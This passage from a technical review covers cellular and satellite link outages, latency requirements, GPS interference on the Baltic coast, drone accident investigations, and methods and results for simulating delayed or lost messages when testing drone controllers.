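Outages are a bigger danger. Sometimes the network records a handover as successful but no data flow afterwards. Melo and colleagues counted an outage when at least one second passed without data shortly after a handover. This happened after 16.9% of handovers at 300 m and 8.1% at 80 m. The median outage lasted about 2 seconds at every height from 80 to 300 m, while an ordinary handover in their model interrupts data for 21 ms. The recordings do not show why the data stopped.

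Many countries limit small drones to about 120 m, so the figure for 80 m is more relevant. If the number of handovers per kilometre at 80 m lies between the values for the ground and for 300 m, a drone would have roughly one outage per kilometre. At 10 m/s, it would have an outage about every 100 seconds and fly 22 m during an outage of 2.2 s. By definition, each of these outages lasts at least 1 s, which is PX4's default timeout for offboard control. A drone that takes its targets from a ground station over such a network could therefore drop out of offboard mode about once per kilometre.

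An outage also leaves the ground station with an old position. Melo and colleagues represent this with a circle around the last reported position, whose radius grows with the age of the report:

*r* = *r*₀ + *v* × age

Here *r*₀ is the ordinary position error and *v* is the drone's top speed. At 14 m/s, an outage of 2.2 s adds 31 m to the radius. If two drones lose contact at the same time, a ground station has to leave room for both circles to guarantee that they are apart, even though the drones' onboard position estimates may be exact.

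Switching cells less often helps only up to a point. In a laboratory test with simulated radio signals, Melo and colleagues lost 43% of packets when the receiver stayed with a fading cell for too long, and 1.9% when it switched before the signal became too weak. They saw the same trade-off in a simulation of drones flying over São Paulo. As they made the network switch less readily, their measure of risk fell and then rose. That measure combines outdated positions, people on the ground and delayed video, and is not a collision probability.

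An average loss rate, such as the 0.56% on the American LTE link, does not show outages of this kind, and Chintareddy and colleagues do not report how their losses clustered.

### How the links compare with the requirements

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, sets latency targets for drone commands according to what the command does. When a person steers with a stick, 99.9% of commands should arrive within 40 ms. When the ground station only sends waypoints, the limit is 1 s. *First Experiments with a 5G-Connected Drone* cites other 3GPP work that suggests a one-way limit of 50 ms and a data rate of 40 to 60 kbit/s. A learned controller on the ground is closer to the stick case if it sends velocity commands and closer to the waypoint case if it picks waypoints.

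These targets are for one direction, but most field teams measure the round trip, because timing one direction requires accurately synchronised clocks at both ends. If a round trip takes more than 100 ms, though, at least one direction still took more than 50 ms. On the American LTE link, about a fifth of round trips took over 150 ms, so at least that share missed the 50 ms target in at least one direction. On Starlink, at least 95% of round trips met the target in both directions.

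Neither link would have met the 99.9% target at any latency limit, because both lost more than 0.1% of their packets. LTE lost 29 of 5,159 (0.56%) and Starlink lost 25 of 3,627 (0.69%).

*5G Aero* (2025) reports that a small drone met the 3GPP latency standard for commands, both with and without a clear line of sight to the antenna. The tests were indoors, where the drone had no view of distant antennas, so the result does not conflict with the outdoor measurements. GSMA's *Aerial Connectivity Joint Activity* (2022), an industry guide to measuring drone links, calls for flight tests but leaves open which environment would be representative. Results from a flat rural area may not apply to a city or a mountain valley.

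Aviation authorities use a different set of measures. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a "required communication performance" for crewed aircraft. JARUS, a group of national drone regulators, adapted it into a "required link performance" for drones. Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, explain the four measures that both share:

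- Transaction time is the longest acceptable time for a complete exchange, such as an instruction and its confirmation.
- Availability is the probability that the link works when someone needs it.
- Continuity is the probability that an exchange finishes in time once it has begun.
- Integrity is the probability that it finishes in time and without errors.

Pang and colleagues model a link that alternates at random between working and not working. If it works for an average of *U* seconds at a time and fails for an average of *D* seconds, its long-run availability is *U*/(*U* + *D*). They measure continuity as the probability that a working link keeps working for another *τ* seconds, which is e^(−*τ*/*U*).

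Availability and continuity don't measure how long each outage lasts, which can matter most for a drone near an obstacle. Suppose one link works for 100 s on average and then fails for 2.2 s, while another works for 1,000 s and then fails for 22 s. Both have an availability of 97.8%, and the second has the better continuity over a 10 s exchange, at 99% compared with 90.5%. But at 10 m/s, a drone flies 22 m during an average outage on the first link and 220 m on the second. A safety requirement for a ground-station controller therefore also needs a limit on outage length or on the age of information.

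The time scales also differ. ICAO's strictest standard type allows 10 s for an exchange because it includes the time a pilot and air traffic controller need to speak. A link that easily meets this limit could still be far too slow for a neural network that sends velocity commands several times a second.

### GPS interference on the Baltic coast

The best-documented recent interference with civilian drones is on the Baltic coast near Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Shortly before the 2025 Zapad military exercise, TV3.lt, a Lithuanian broadcaster's news site, reported that dozens of drones had gone missing along the Lithuanian coast. The figure is not official, and some of the evidence comes from drone owners' online posts. A researcher at Klaipėda University showed reporters a €10,000 drone that had crashed into the dunes after what he called a loss of connection.

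Some operators stopped flying, including lifeguards in the resort of Palanga, who grounded their drone because it might fall on someone. They had used it to drop lifebuoys to swimmers and credited it with 15 rescues the summer before. A professional pilot told TV3.lt that a skilled operator can still land a drone that has lost GPS and is drifting with the wind.

The researcher advised other owners to use RTK, which corrects satellite measurements with data from a ground station of known position. RTK can reduce the error to about a centimetre, but it still needs the satellite signals, so it cannot replace them when they are jammed.

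Official counts of navigation interference exist for crewed aircraft. A deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator told Diena.lt that the agency recorded about 350 cases of interference a week, and about 600 false signals from the Russian side. The head of the country's air navigation service counted about 15 go-arounds that year, in which an aircraft broke off its landing and tried again. Two aircraft diverted from Vilnius to other airports. Despite hundreds of interference reports a week, there were few visible disruptions, partly because airliners have other navigation systems and can use ground beacons, backups that small drones usually lack.

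According to the regulator, Russia acknowledged for the first time, through the International Telecommunication Union, that its activities cause interference. Russia said it was protecting its own facilities.

Interference at low altitude was new, as earlier disruption had mostly affected aircraft above 3 km. A drone operator who had lost an aircraft over the sea showed Diena.lt that his receiver picked up 31 satellites at 60 m, and said it would lose some of them above 80 m. He called this spoofing, but a falling number of satellites is more typical of jamming. A drone higher up has a clearer line of sight to a distant jammer, as it does to distant mobile antennas.

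A professional drone operator on the Polish coast told RMF24 that red warnings filled her display before her drone began to fall. She had expected it to return to its starting point after losing the signal, but it flew off in an unknown direction. She found the wreck after searching for an hour. The Polish Air Navigation Services Agency had warned of jamming and spoofing in the area, and of a high probability that drones would fly away or crash. Her account is consistent with a false or missing GPS position, but she gave no flight log that could rule out another fault.

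GPS interference also affects crewed aircraft. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that flew into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise had disabled its GPS. The order of events alone does not establish that the jamming caused the crash.

### Two official investigations

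In July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder, an uncrewed demonstrator for a planned racing vehicle, during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot's team operated a kill switch to stop the motors, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 ft, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran out. It fell into a field about 40 m from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

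The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found in 2021 that the builders had not designed or tested the aircraft to any recognised standard, and that its build quality was poor. The operator's safety case contained untrue statements, and the Civil Aviation Authority had not inspected the aircraft before allowing it to fly. The last safeguard depended on the aircraft receiving and acting on a signal from the ground. A drone that has stopped responding to its pilot may not respond to that signal either, which is a reason to put at least one safeguard on board and test it with the link switched off.

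The second case began with faulty preparation on the ground. During a holiday drone show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, several drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the planned flight paths were not aligned with the drones' actual positions, and the final launch file had not reached every drone. These errors changed the flight paths and brought the drones closer to the audience.

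The Orlando accident can be explained without a slow link or lost GPS. Each drone could have had an accurate position and still followed the wrong path, because part of the fleet lacked the latest data. A check before take-off that every drone holds the same version of the plan could detect this problem, but a timeout on incoming messages would not.

Neither investigation found that a learned controller had failed. A person flew the Airspeeder by remote control, and the show drones followed prepared paths. The Baltic news reports do not mention a learned controller either. So these incidents show what can go wrong with links, positioning and shared data, but they are not direct evidence about neural networks in flight.

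### What incident records leave out

Estimating the risk of losing a drone requires the number of flights as well as the number of losses. If 50 drones crash on a coast in a summer, the loss rate is 10% for 500 flights and 0.1% for 50,000. No authority quoted in the Baltic reports gives the number of drone flights, so those reports cannot be used to calculate how much more dangerous interference made flying.

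Incident reports mostly leave out near misses. A two-second outage over an empty field usually causes no damage, so the operator has no reason to report it, although the same outage beside a building could cause a crash. The 5G recordings suggest that such harmless outages are far more common than accidents. Operators may also misjudge the cause of a crash, for example by blaming jamming that has been in the news when the crash began with a faulty motor. If the drone sinks at sea, its log is lost too.

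Late data are especially hard to recognise after an incident. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a delayed or manipulated command link does not necessarily look like a lost one. The drone may still respond to a simple connectivity test while the operator sees an outdated position or is mistaken about what the drone is doing. An accident report might then list pilot error or a control fault and omit the age of the data.

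To establish that stale data caused a collision, an investigator would need to know when each measurement was taken, when it arrived and when the controller used it. The clocks on the drone and at the ground station would have to be aligned. For a learned controller, the log would also have to contain the network's exact inputs and outputs and the version of the network in use. The investigator could then rerun that network with fresh data and see whether it would have chosen a different action.

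## How to simulate realistic delays and outages

A simulator can log all the timings that accident records usually lack, and it can repeat a flight with fresh data. Both are useful only if the simulated link behaves like a real one. The figures below come from calculations, network emulators and simulations, and most of the simulated controllers were hand-written, not learned.

### A layer between the drone and the controller

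In a standard reinforcement-learning simulator, the controller observes the exact current state and its command takes effect immediately. A software layer between the controller and the simulator can add a simulated communication link without changing either. In this pseudocode, the controller runs at the ground station. The downlink carries observations from the drone, and the uplink carries commands back.

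```
function send(link, data, now):
    if link.is_down(now):
        return                        # the message never arrives
    arrival = now + link.draw_delay(now)
    link.queue.add(arrival, stamp = now, data)

function receive(link, now):
    is_new = false
    for each message in link.queue with arrival <= now:
        remove message from link.queue
        if message.stamp > link.newest.stamp:
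            link.newest = message     # otherwise discard it as out of date
            is_new = true
    return link.newest.data, now - link.newest.stamp, is_new

every 0.01 s of simulated time:
    every tenth step: send(downlink, drone.observe(), now)
    observation, age, is_new = receive(downlink, now)
    if is_new: send(uplink, controller(observation, age), now)
    command, command_age, _ = receive(uplink, now)
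    if command_age > timeout: command = fallback()
    drone.apply(command)
```

The drone sends a timestamped observation ten times a second. The layer either drops the message or draws a delay and holds the message in a queue until that delay has passed. If a newer message has already arrived, the layer discards the late one. Otherwise, it passes the observation and its age to the controller, and it can include the pending commands.

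The loop runs every 0.01 s because the layer detects an arrival only at the next step. With a 0.1 s loop, two 0.03 s delays, one in each direction, would add up to 0.2 s instead of 0.06 s. All times must be measured in simulated time. If a training simulator runs 20 times faster than real time, a real pause of 0.1 s becomes a 2 s delay for the drone.

When no command arrives, this drone repeats its last one until the timeout and then switches to a fallback. The ground station sends a command only after it receives a new observation, so an outage in either direction eventually triggers the timeout. If the station kept sending commands during a downlink outage, the drone would receive new commands based on an old position, and the timeout would never expire. The drone could detect this only if each command carried the timestamp of the observation it was based on.

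The rule for what the aircraft does when messages are missing can affect the results as much as the link does, so a study has to state it. Pang and colleagues simulated a remotely piloted F-16 with a classical controller and set its manoeuvre commands to zero whenever the link failed, which returned the aircraft to straight and level flight. This rule is reasonable at 4,000 ft, but it would not stop a small drone from hitting a wall.

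Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) use a more elaborate rule in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*. Each message from the controller contains a table of future commands, with one row for each possible delay. If a message based on the observation from step 17 arrives at step 20, the robot uses the third row. It executes the first command in that row, continues along the row until a newer message arrives, and repeats the last command if the row runs out. The robot's own clock measures the whole round trip, so the two ends don't need synchronised clocks. They tested the method on simulated walking robots, not drones.

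If the learned controller runs on board, only data from outside the drone, such as new targets and the positions of other aircraft, need to pass through the layer. Onboard sensor readings bypass it.

### Delay and loss models

The functions `is_down` and `draw_delay` can use any of several models.

| Model | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Delivers every message after the same time | No jitter |
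| Uniform random delay | Draws each delay from a range, independently | Slow messages do not cluster |
| Independent loss | Drops each message with the same probability | Long outages almost never occur |
| Two-state loss | Switches the link between a good and a bad state | Outage lengths follow one simple distribution |
| Trace replay | Repeats delays and losses recorded on a real link | The link does not respond to the drone's movements |

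A fixed delay is best for finding the point at which a controller starts to oscillate, because nothing else varies. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026), a set of tests for cooperating robots, uses fixed delays of up to 500 ms.

Uniform random delays add jitter, but they also reorder messages. With delays between 0 and 200 ms, the next message overtakes 12.5% of messages at ten messages a second and about 40% at 50 a second. Since the receiver keeps only the newest data, a fast message soon replaces a slow one, and the age of information stays low. On a congested link, though, the messages behind a slow one are usually slow too. If the real network delivers messages in order, the layer can do the same by never letting a message arrive before the one sent ahead of it.

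Trace replay preserves such patterns, including ones that nobody thought to model, like the regular jumps in Starlink's latency. Wikman and colleagues used recorded Wi-Fi delays as well as artificial ones, and found that the recorded delays were correlated over time. But a trace fixes the time at which each outage begins, so if the simulated drone turns back or flies more slowly than it did in the recorded flight, the outage happens in the wrong place.

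### Bursty loss

*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) describes independent loss as the usual assumption in research on controllers that learn to act over a network. The common alternative is the Gilbert-Elliott model, which E. N. Gilbert and E. O. Elliott developed in the 1960s for channels with bursts of noise. The link is in either a good or a bad state. Between one message and the next, it goes from good to bad with probability *p* and from bad to good with probability *r*. In the simplest version, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad state. The average loss rate *q* and the mean burst length *B*, in messages, are then

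*q* = *p*/(*p* + *r*) and *B* = 1/*r*

A designer usually knows the loss rate and burst length and needs the probabilities. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, gives the reverse formulas:

*r* = 1/*B* and *p* = *qr*/(1 − *q*)

Suppose a drone receives ten messages a second, loses 30% on average, and has bursts that average 2 s, or 20 messages. Then *r* is 0.05 and *p* is about 0.021, so the link works for 4.7 s on average and then fails for 2 s. The chance that the next ten messages all fail to arrive is the chance that the link is down for the first one, times the chance that it stays down for the other nine:

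0.3 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 19%

With independent loss, the chance that ten consecutive messages are all lost is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Although both links lose 30% of their messages, a run of at least ten losses begins about every 11 seconds on the bursty link and about every 7 hours on the link with independent loss. A controller tested with independent loss would therefore almost never encounter such a run. During a run of exactly ten losses, a drone moving at 10 m/s flies 11 m on the same data, in addition to the distance due to latency.

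The general version has a separate loss probability for each state. Bansal and Gangwani, for example, simulate a link that loses 2% of messages in the good state and 95% in the bad one. In *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026), the links between drones lose 10% of messages, either independently or in bursts that average 0.5 s. With those bursts, at ten messages a second, the chance that a given ten consecutive messages are all lost is 1.3%.

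The probabilities *p* and *r* apply per message, so leaving them unchanged when the message rate changes can cause errors. If the designer in the example raises the rate to 50 a second and leaves *r* at 0.05, the average burst still contains 20 messages but lasts only 0.4 s.

The continuous-time form avoids this problem. It is Pang and colleagues' on/off link, with working times (mean *U*) and outages (mean *D*) drawn from exponential distributions. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *τ* seconds is e^(−*τ*/*D*). If the link is down for one message, the chance that it is also down for a message *T* seconds later is

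*q* + (1 − *q*) e^(−*T*(1/*U* + 1/*D*)), where *q* = *D*/(*U* + *D*)

For *U* = 4.67 s, *D* = 2 s and *T* = 0.1 s, this is 0.952, and the chance of ten losses in a row is again about 19%. The same simulated outage can now interrupt commands, position reports and video, even if their message rates differ.

Simulations should vary *U* and *D* separately. Pang and colleagues simulated availabilities from 50% to 100%, but they made the switching rates, 1/*U* and 1/*D*, add up to one. At 95% availability the link worked for 20 s on average and failed for 1.05 s, and at 50% it worked for 2 s and failed for 2 s. The mean outage was therefore never longer than 2 s. They simulated each of two scenarios more than a million times, but very few of the outages can have lasted 10 s.

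Fitting *D* to field records requires correcting for missing short outages. The median outage in the 5G recordings was about 2 s, but the researchers counted only outages of at least 1 s. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, the time left after the first second has the same distribution as a whole outage. The median of all outages would then be about 1 s, which gives a mean *D* of about 1.4 s and means that about half of all outages would be too short to be counted. If real outages have a longer tail, the model will produce too few long outages, which are the most dangerous. *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott* (2026) instead connects the two-state model to the physics of radio fading.

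### GPS loss as a growing error

A simulator that replaces the position with zeros when GPS fails gives the controller a wrong position, usually the origin of the map. A network may also learn to treat the zeros as an alarm, which it won't get from a real state estimator, because dead reckoning produces normal-looking positions. A simple model adds the growing error to the true position:

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ + *v*₀*t* + ½*bt*²

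Here *e*₀ and *v*₀ are the errors in position and speed at the moment of GPS loss, and *b* is an uncorrected accelerometer bias. The simulator draws new values and directions for each outage. A bias of 0.05 m/s², which an attitude error of only 0.3 degrees would also produce, gives 0.6 m of error after 5 s, 2.5 m after 10 s and 90 m after 60 s. An initial speed error of 0.1 m/s adds 1 m after 10 s and 6 m after 60 s. If a downward camera measures speed, the quadratic term mostly disappears and the error grows roughly in proportion to time.

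The simulation also needs the autopilot's checks, such as PX4's default 5 s limit on dead reckoning. Without them, the learned controller may fly on for 60 s in simulation when the real autopilot would have intervened. When GPS returns after 10 s, the position estimate moves back by 2.5 m, and the controller may respond as if a gust had pushed the drone. A more faithful method is to run the real estimator inside the simulator and withhold the GPS readings. A learned controller that uses raw GPS fixes gets no drifting estimate, so the simulator should freeze the last fix and let its age grow.

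In *SafeSpect*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2025) adopted a similar design after pilots commented on their virtual-reality simulator of a building inspection, in which people rather than a learned controller fly the drone. At first, GPS disappeared suddenly, which one professional pilot said did not feel realistic. Another explained that visual sensors normally keep a drone fairly stable, so "the drift of global positioning should be a gradual process". The researchers replaced the sudden loss with zones along the façade where the signal fades as the drone enters and recovers as it leaves. When the signal is gone, the drone drifts with a wind that changes in strength and direction.

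This is the opinion of two pilots about ordinary inspection flights. A jammer can remove every satellite signal at once, but the position error still starts small and grows, so the same drift model applies.

### Failures that occur together

Tall buildings can block GPS and the command link at the same time. If each is unavailable 5% of the time and the simulator draws the failures independently, the drone loses both 0.25% of the time. If the same buildings cause all the failures, it loses both 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. A drone that has lost both can't use the usual responses to a lost link, hovering and returning home.

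The simplest remedy is a shared on/off switch. Suppose the shared switch is off 2% of the time, and GPS and the link each have their own switch, off 3% of the time. Each signal still fails about 5% of the time, but both fail together 2.1% of the time. Drones that use the same mobile cell also need a shared switch. Otherwise the simulated ground station will nearly always keep contact with at least one of two approaching drones.

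Simulated outages are more realistic when they depend on a map of the buildings than when a random switch triggers them. At each step, the simulator draws a straight line from the drone to the antenna and to each satellite, and blocks the signal if a building crosses the line. A receiver normally needs four satellites to compute a position. Outages then occur beside buildings, where an error of 2 m can cause a collision, whereas a random switch puts most of them in open air. The drone can also restore the link by flying back the way it came, a useful response that training with random outages would never reward.

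Real signals also bend around corners and reflect off walls, so a drone can still receive them when the line of sight is blocked. With a reflected GPS signal, the receiver may still report a position, but an incorrect one, because the signal has travelled farther than the direct path. Existing tools may need extra work to include buildings. *UAV Communications* (2024) reported that the then-current release of ns-3, a widely used network simulator, had no direct way to place obstacles in a scenario, and added buildings and trees to it.

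### From DAMIAN to coupled simulators

DAMIAN (Delay-Aware MultI-Aerial Navigation) was an early environment for training teams of drones with simulated delays. Brunori and Iocchi presented it in 2024 in *A Delay-Aware DRL-Based Environment for Cooperative Multi-UAV Systems in Multi-Purpose Scenarios* and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on reinforcement learning for several drones that considered delays. Users can delay actions, observations or both. The simulation, the drones, the central server and the collection of training data can each run on a separate clock.

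When an observation arrives late, DAMIAN inserts it into the stored history at the time it describes and recalculates the rewards before the next learning step. This helps the algorithm credit the right actions, but the drone still has to act without the late observation.

Brunori and Iocchi tested DAMIAN on a search for a stationary sound source, with delayed observations and a limit of 15 moves. They compared PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a delay-aware version of it. With one drone, the delay-aware version learned more slowly but ended with a slightly higher reward. With three drones, it earned a higher reward than standard PPO, close to the reward achieved without delay. Each test used a single random seed and measured reward, not collisions. The simulated drones follow their planned paths perfectly and exchange data only after landing, so a late message can't leave a drone flying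 towards a wall.

DAMIAN's users choose the delays themselves, whereas a network simulator calculates them from the traffic and the radio channel. In *UavNetSim-v1* (2025), a Python simulator for networks of drones, the delay is the time a packet spends queuing, waiting for a free channel, being transmitted and retransmitted, and travelling through the air. The travel time is negligible, at about 3 microseconds per kilometre. Queues and waiting times grow as more drones share the channel, so delays recorded with one drone will probably be too short for a fleet of twenty.

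To study collisions, the flight and network simulators have to advance together so that delays can affect the flights. At each step, the flight simulator passes on the drones' positions, the network simulator works out which messages arrive, and the controllers act on those messages. In this setup, the network simulator replaces `is_down` and `draw_delay` in the pseudocode. *Diverge-Merge Formation and MAC Control in Structured Airspace* (2026) instead simulates the flights in Python first and then replays the trajectories in ns-3, which shows how much traffic the network can handle but not how delays would change the flights. Running the simulators together is slow, so a practical compromise is to train with a statistical model and use the coupled simulation only for testing.

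*Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* simulates full flight physics and models the communication link statistically. Its 14 quadrotors fly in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and exchange messages through the robotics framework ROS 2, with delays of 20, 50 or 200 ms. The controller is hand-written, and the code is public.

In 2026, researchers were still publishing work based on ns-3, Gazebo and netem, a Linux tool that delays and drops real network packets. A publication date doesn't show whether anyone still maintains a tool, so it is worth checking the release histories of DAMIAN and UavNetSim-v1 before building on either.

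### Checking the simulated link

Netem is useful for testing a controller's actual software in real time, but its settings can be misleading. Bouazizi examined it in an open testbed for AI traffic on mobile networks, without drones. With 0.1% loss and 25% correlation between successive losses, a setting meant to produce bursts, netem's loss algorithm produced no losses in 10 million draws, compared with about 10,000 when the correlation was zero. A tester could easily conclude that a controller had coped with bursty loss when netem had dropped no packets.

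A second fault made the link worse than intended. The testbed's software used the intended loss rate as *p*, the probability of entering the bad state. A profile labelled 1% therefore had an expected loss rate of 2.8%, and one labelled 3% had 7%.

Netem also draws a separate delay for each packet, which can change the order in which packets arrive. In tests that Bouazizi cites, with bursts of eight packets every 40 ms, 53 to 66% of packets arrived out of order. Reordering could affect a drone that streams video to an edge server. It hardly matters for one short position report every 100 ms, because the time between reports is much longer than the typical variation in delay. In each case, the safest check is to measure the delays, losses, burst lengths and message order that the link actually produces.

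### Simplifications that make results look too good

Simulating message losses as independent can make a weak countermeasure look strong. Bansal and Gangwani had scripted agents on a grid follow waypoints from a coordinator, and an average of 40% of messages were lost. When they sent every message twice, the share of waypoints reached rose from 55% to 86% with independent loss, but only from 58% to 68% with bursty loss, because both copies often fell into the same burst. They also left out the extra congestion the duplicates would cause.

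Average delay is misleading if it covers only the messages that arrive, because a link that drops all its slow messages will have a low average. In *Diverge-Merge Formation and MAC Control in Structured Airspace*, one apparent advantage in delay came with severe packet loss. Age of information avoids this problem because it keeps rising until a newer message arrives.

Short test flights contain few outages. If a link works for 100 seconds on average before an outage and every flight starts with a working link, about 90% of 10-second flights have no outage. The average result then mostly describes normal flight, so flights with an outage need separate results.

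The pseudocode makes the test too easy because it uses the same clock to timestamp messages and measure their age. On a real link without synchronised clocks, a 50 ms offset can make a 150 ms old observation appear only 100 ms old. Adding a random offset to the timestamps tests whether the controller can tolerate this error.

A simulation can also restore control too soon after an outage. In Pang and colleagues' model, the first command after the link returns is based on the aircraft's state up to 0.2 s earlier, when the link was still down. A real ground station would first need to receive a new observation, so control would return one round trip later. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels another 2 m in 0.2 s.

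## Simulation experiments that measure the damage

Most of the simulation experiments below measure how many vehicles reach their goals, and only some measure collisions. Results for hand-written controllers come first because researchers have tested these controllers over a wider range of delays, and the results help interpret the fewer tests on learned controllers.

### Waypoints that arrive late or not at all

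In the AgentComm-Bench waypoint task run by Bansal and Gangwani, a coordinator sends each of four scripted agents three waypoints, one after the other, on a 20-by-20 grid. The experiment has no learned components. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the score is the share of waypoints the team reaches. Each setting has 30 episodes, so each score is based on 360 waypoints.

| Disruption at its most severe | Waypoints reached |
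|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Latency of 500 ms | 65.8% |
| Agents' clocks up to 10 steps out of line | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| No bandwidth left | 3.6% |
| Stored data not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| Agents that never communicate | 3.6% |

Agents without a waypoint wander at random, which is why the lowest scores are so similar. The difference between 2.5% and 3.6% is only four waypoints out of 360. The score dropped abruptly when the agents' stored data had gone eight steps without being refreshed.

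The packet-loss result probably depends on what the agents do when no message arrives. At 80% loss, a message gets through about once every five steps. A waypoint stays the same until the agent reaches it, so an agent that remembered its last waypoint would lose little time. A score as low as 10% suggests that the agents wandered whenever no message arrived. Hold-last-command would probably have helped here, although it can fly a drone into a wall during an outage.

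The time limit also lowers the scores. Two random cells on this grid are about 13 moves apart, so an agent that moves one cell per step needs roughly 40 of the 50 steps to reach three waypoints. Bansal and Gangwani equate 500 ms with 10 to 15 steps. Many agents in the latency test may therefore have run out of time while waiting for their next waypoint, which is a much milder failure than a crash.

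### Why old content can do more harm than missing content

In a second task, the same four agents detect objects on the grid and share maps of what they have found. Each agent merges the maps by taking the highest value reported for each cell. The F1 score combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Without disruption, it was 95.8 out of 100.

Lost messages did not change this score, even at 80% loss. A map that never arrives adds nothing to the maximum, and each agent still has its own detections. Those detections were enough for this task, since agents that never communicated also scored 95.8. The result shows that merging maps by taking the maximum tolerates lost messages, but not that a team could manage without data it needs.

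Outdated maps reduced the score to 14.0. If an old map shows an object in a cell that is now empty, the maximum keeps that object, even if every current map shows the cell as empty. Assuming the agents still found every real object, a score of 14 means only about one detection in 13 was real. Bansal and Gangwani tried giving older maps less weight, but the score stayed at 14.0 because the weights don't affect the maximum.

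The size of this drop is less reliable than its direction. The score was 14.0 whether the data were 4 or 20 steps old, so the experiment doesn't show how the harm grows as data age. Latency had no effect in this task, but a map of moving obstacles that arrives late would contain the same kind of error. A drone that builds an obstacle map from shared data should delete outdated entries before merging, because otherwise it may brake or swerve for aircraft that left long ago.

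### Delays that send an aircraft in circles

Pang and colleagues flew their simulated F-16 along two routes, with a hand-written autopilot and no other aircraft. The harder route has four waypoints and a turn as tight as the aircraft can manage, and the easier one has three waypoints. They ran 1,124,413 simulations of the harder route and 1,109,958 of the easier one. Each run used a latency between 0 and 100 ms in each direction and an availability between 50% and 100%. Each combination of these two settings was tested in only about 22 runs per route.

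The share of completed routes fell slowly at first and then steeply as latency rose and link availability dropped. On the easier route, the success rate was still high with a latency of 80 ms each way if the link was nearly always available.

On the harder route, a small increase in latency sometimes turned failure into success. With a link that never failed, the aircraft completed the route at latencies of 62 and 64 ms each way, but circled the last waypoint indefinitely at 63 and 65 ms. (One sentence in the paper prints these latencies ten times too small.) An extra millisecond each way adds 2 ms to the round trip, during which the aircraft flies about 33 cm.

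The circling began when the autopilot tried to reach the waypoint with its tightest turn and kept missing. At a slightly different latency, it abandoned the turn, flew farther out and made a new approach. Pang and colleagues attribute the circling to a resonance between the delay and the turn. They expect the exact latencies to be specific to this route and controller, but suspect that a longer delay may sometimes give a better result in other systems too.

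This failure appears at 63 ms of latency and disappears at 64, so tests in 50 ms steps, like those Bansal and Gangwani used, would miss it. Jitter on a real link might push the aircraft out of its circle, but the simulation didn't test this because it kept latency constant within each run.

The F-16 study also simulates a harsher condition than most drones would face, because it delays the commands to the control surfaces. This makes the link part of the loop that keeps the aircraft stable, whereas drones normally run that loop on board. A total delay of 130 ms would be far less serious on a link that carried only waypoints.

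### Late positions of other aircraft

A delay in learning where other drones are can cause a collision even if each drone knows its own position perfectly. Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues (2026), in *RVC-NMPC*, tested this with a hand-written controller for fast quadrotors. The controller runs 100 times a second, planning the motor thrusts for the next moments and ruling out velocities that would lead to a collision. To do this, it needs the current position and velocity of every nearby drone.

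Krátký and colleagues simulated four drones that started on a circle with a radius of 10 m and each flew to the opposite side, so their direct paths all crossed in the middle. They delayed the positions the drones shared by up to 400 ms and reduced updates to as few as two a second, running 100 flights for each combination of delay and update rate. The controller tolerated 50 ms of delay and 10 updates a second, but collisions were much more common beyond 100 ms or below 10 updates a second. Even with no collisions in 100 flights, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3%.

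With a 100 ms delay and 10 updates a second, a drone's data about another drone are 0.2 s old just before the next update arrives. Krátký and colleagues use two settings for circle crossings, and the faster one limits drones to 20 m/s and 40 m/s². At those limits, the other drone can travel up to 4 m in 0.2 s and change its velocity by up to 8 m/s.

The controller doesn't treat the old position as current, though. It assumes that the other drone has kept flying at its last reported velocity, so it goes wrong only if that drone has accelerated. If the acceleration is *a* and the data are *t* seconds old, the position error is

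½*at*²

At an acceleration of 40 m/s², the position error is 0.45 m for data 0.15 s old, 0.8 m at 0.2 s and 5 m at 0.5 s. The simulation counts a collision when the centres of two drones come within 0.5 m of each other. Because the error grows with the square of the data's age, a small further delay can use up the remaining safety margin, which fits the sharp rise in collisions.

The same controller tolerated random errors of about 1 m in the reported positions and 2 m/s in the velocities, but it had trouble with delays, even though a 0.2 s delay causes an error of only 0.8 m. Random errors partly cancel out because they change with every update, while the error from a delay points the same way for as long as the other drone keeps accelerating. Adding random noise to positions is therefore a poor substitute for simulating the delay.

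*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a much larger simulation that seems at first to contradict these limits. It tests 150 drones with delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. Its controller is also hand-written and uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the drone is from an unsafe state. At each step, the controller searches for the command closest to the intended one that keeps this measure from shrinking too fast. Sometimes no command satisfies the conditions for all neighbours at once.

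In two of three layouts, one with converging routes and one with head-on traffic, the success rate fell only from about 96% with a 1 s delay to just above 92% with a 5 s delay. These drones tolerated delays up to 50 times as long as the 100 ms delay that caused problems for the four fast quadrotors.

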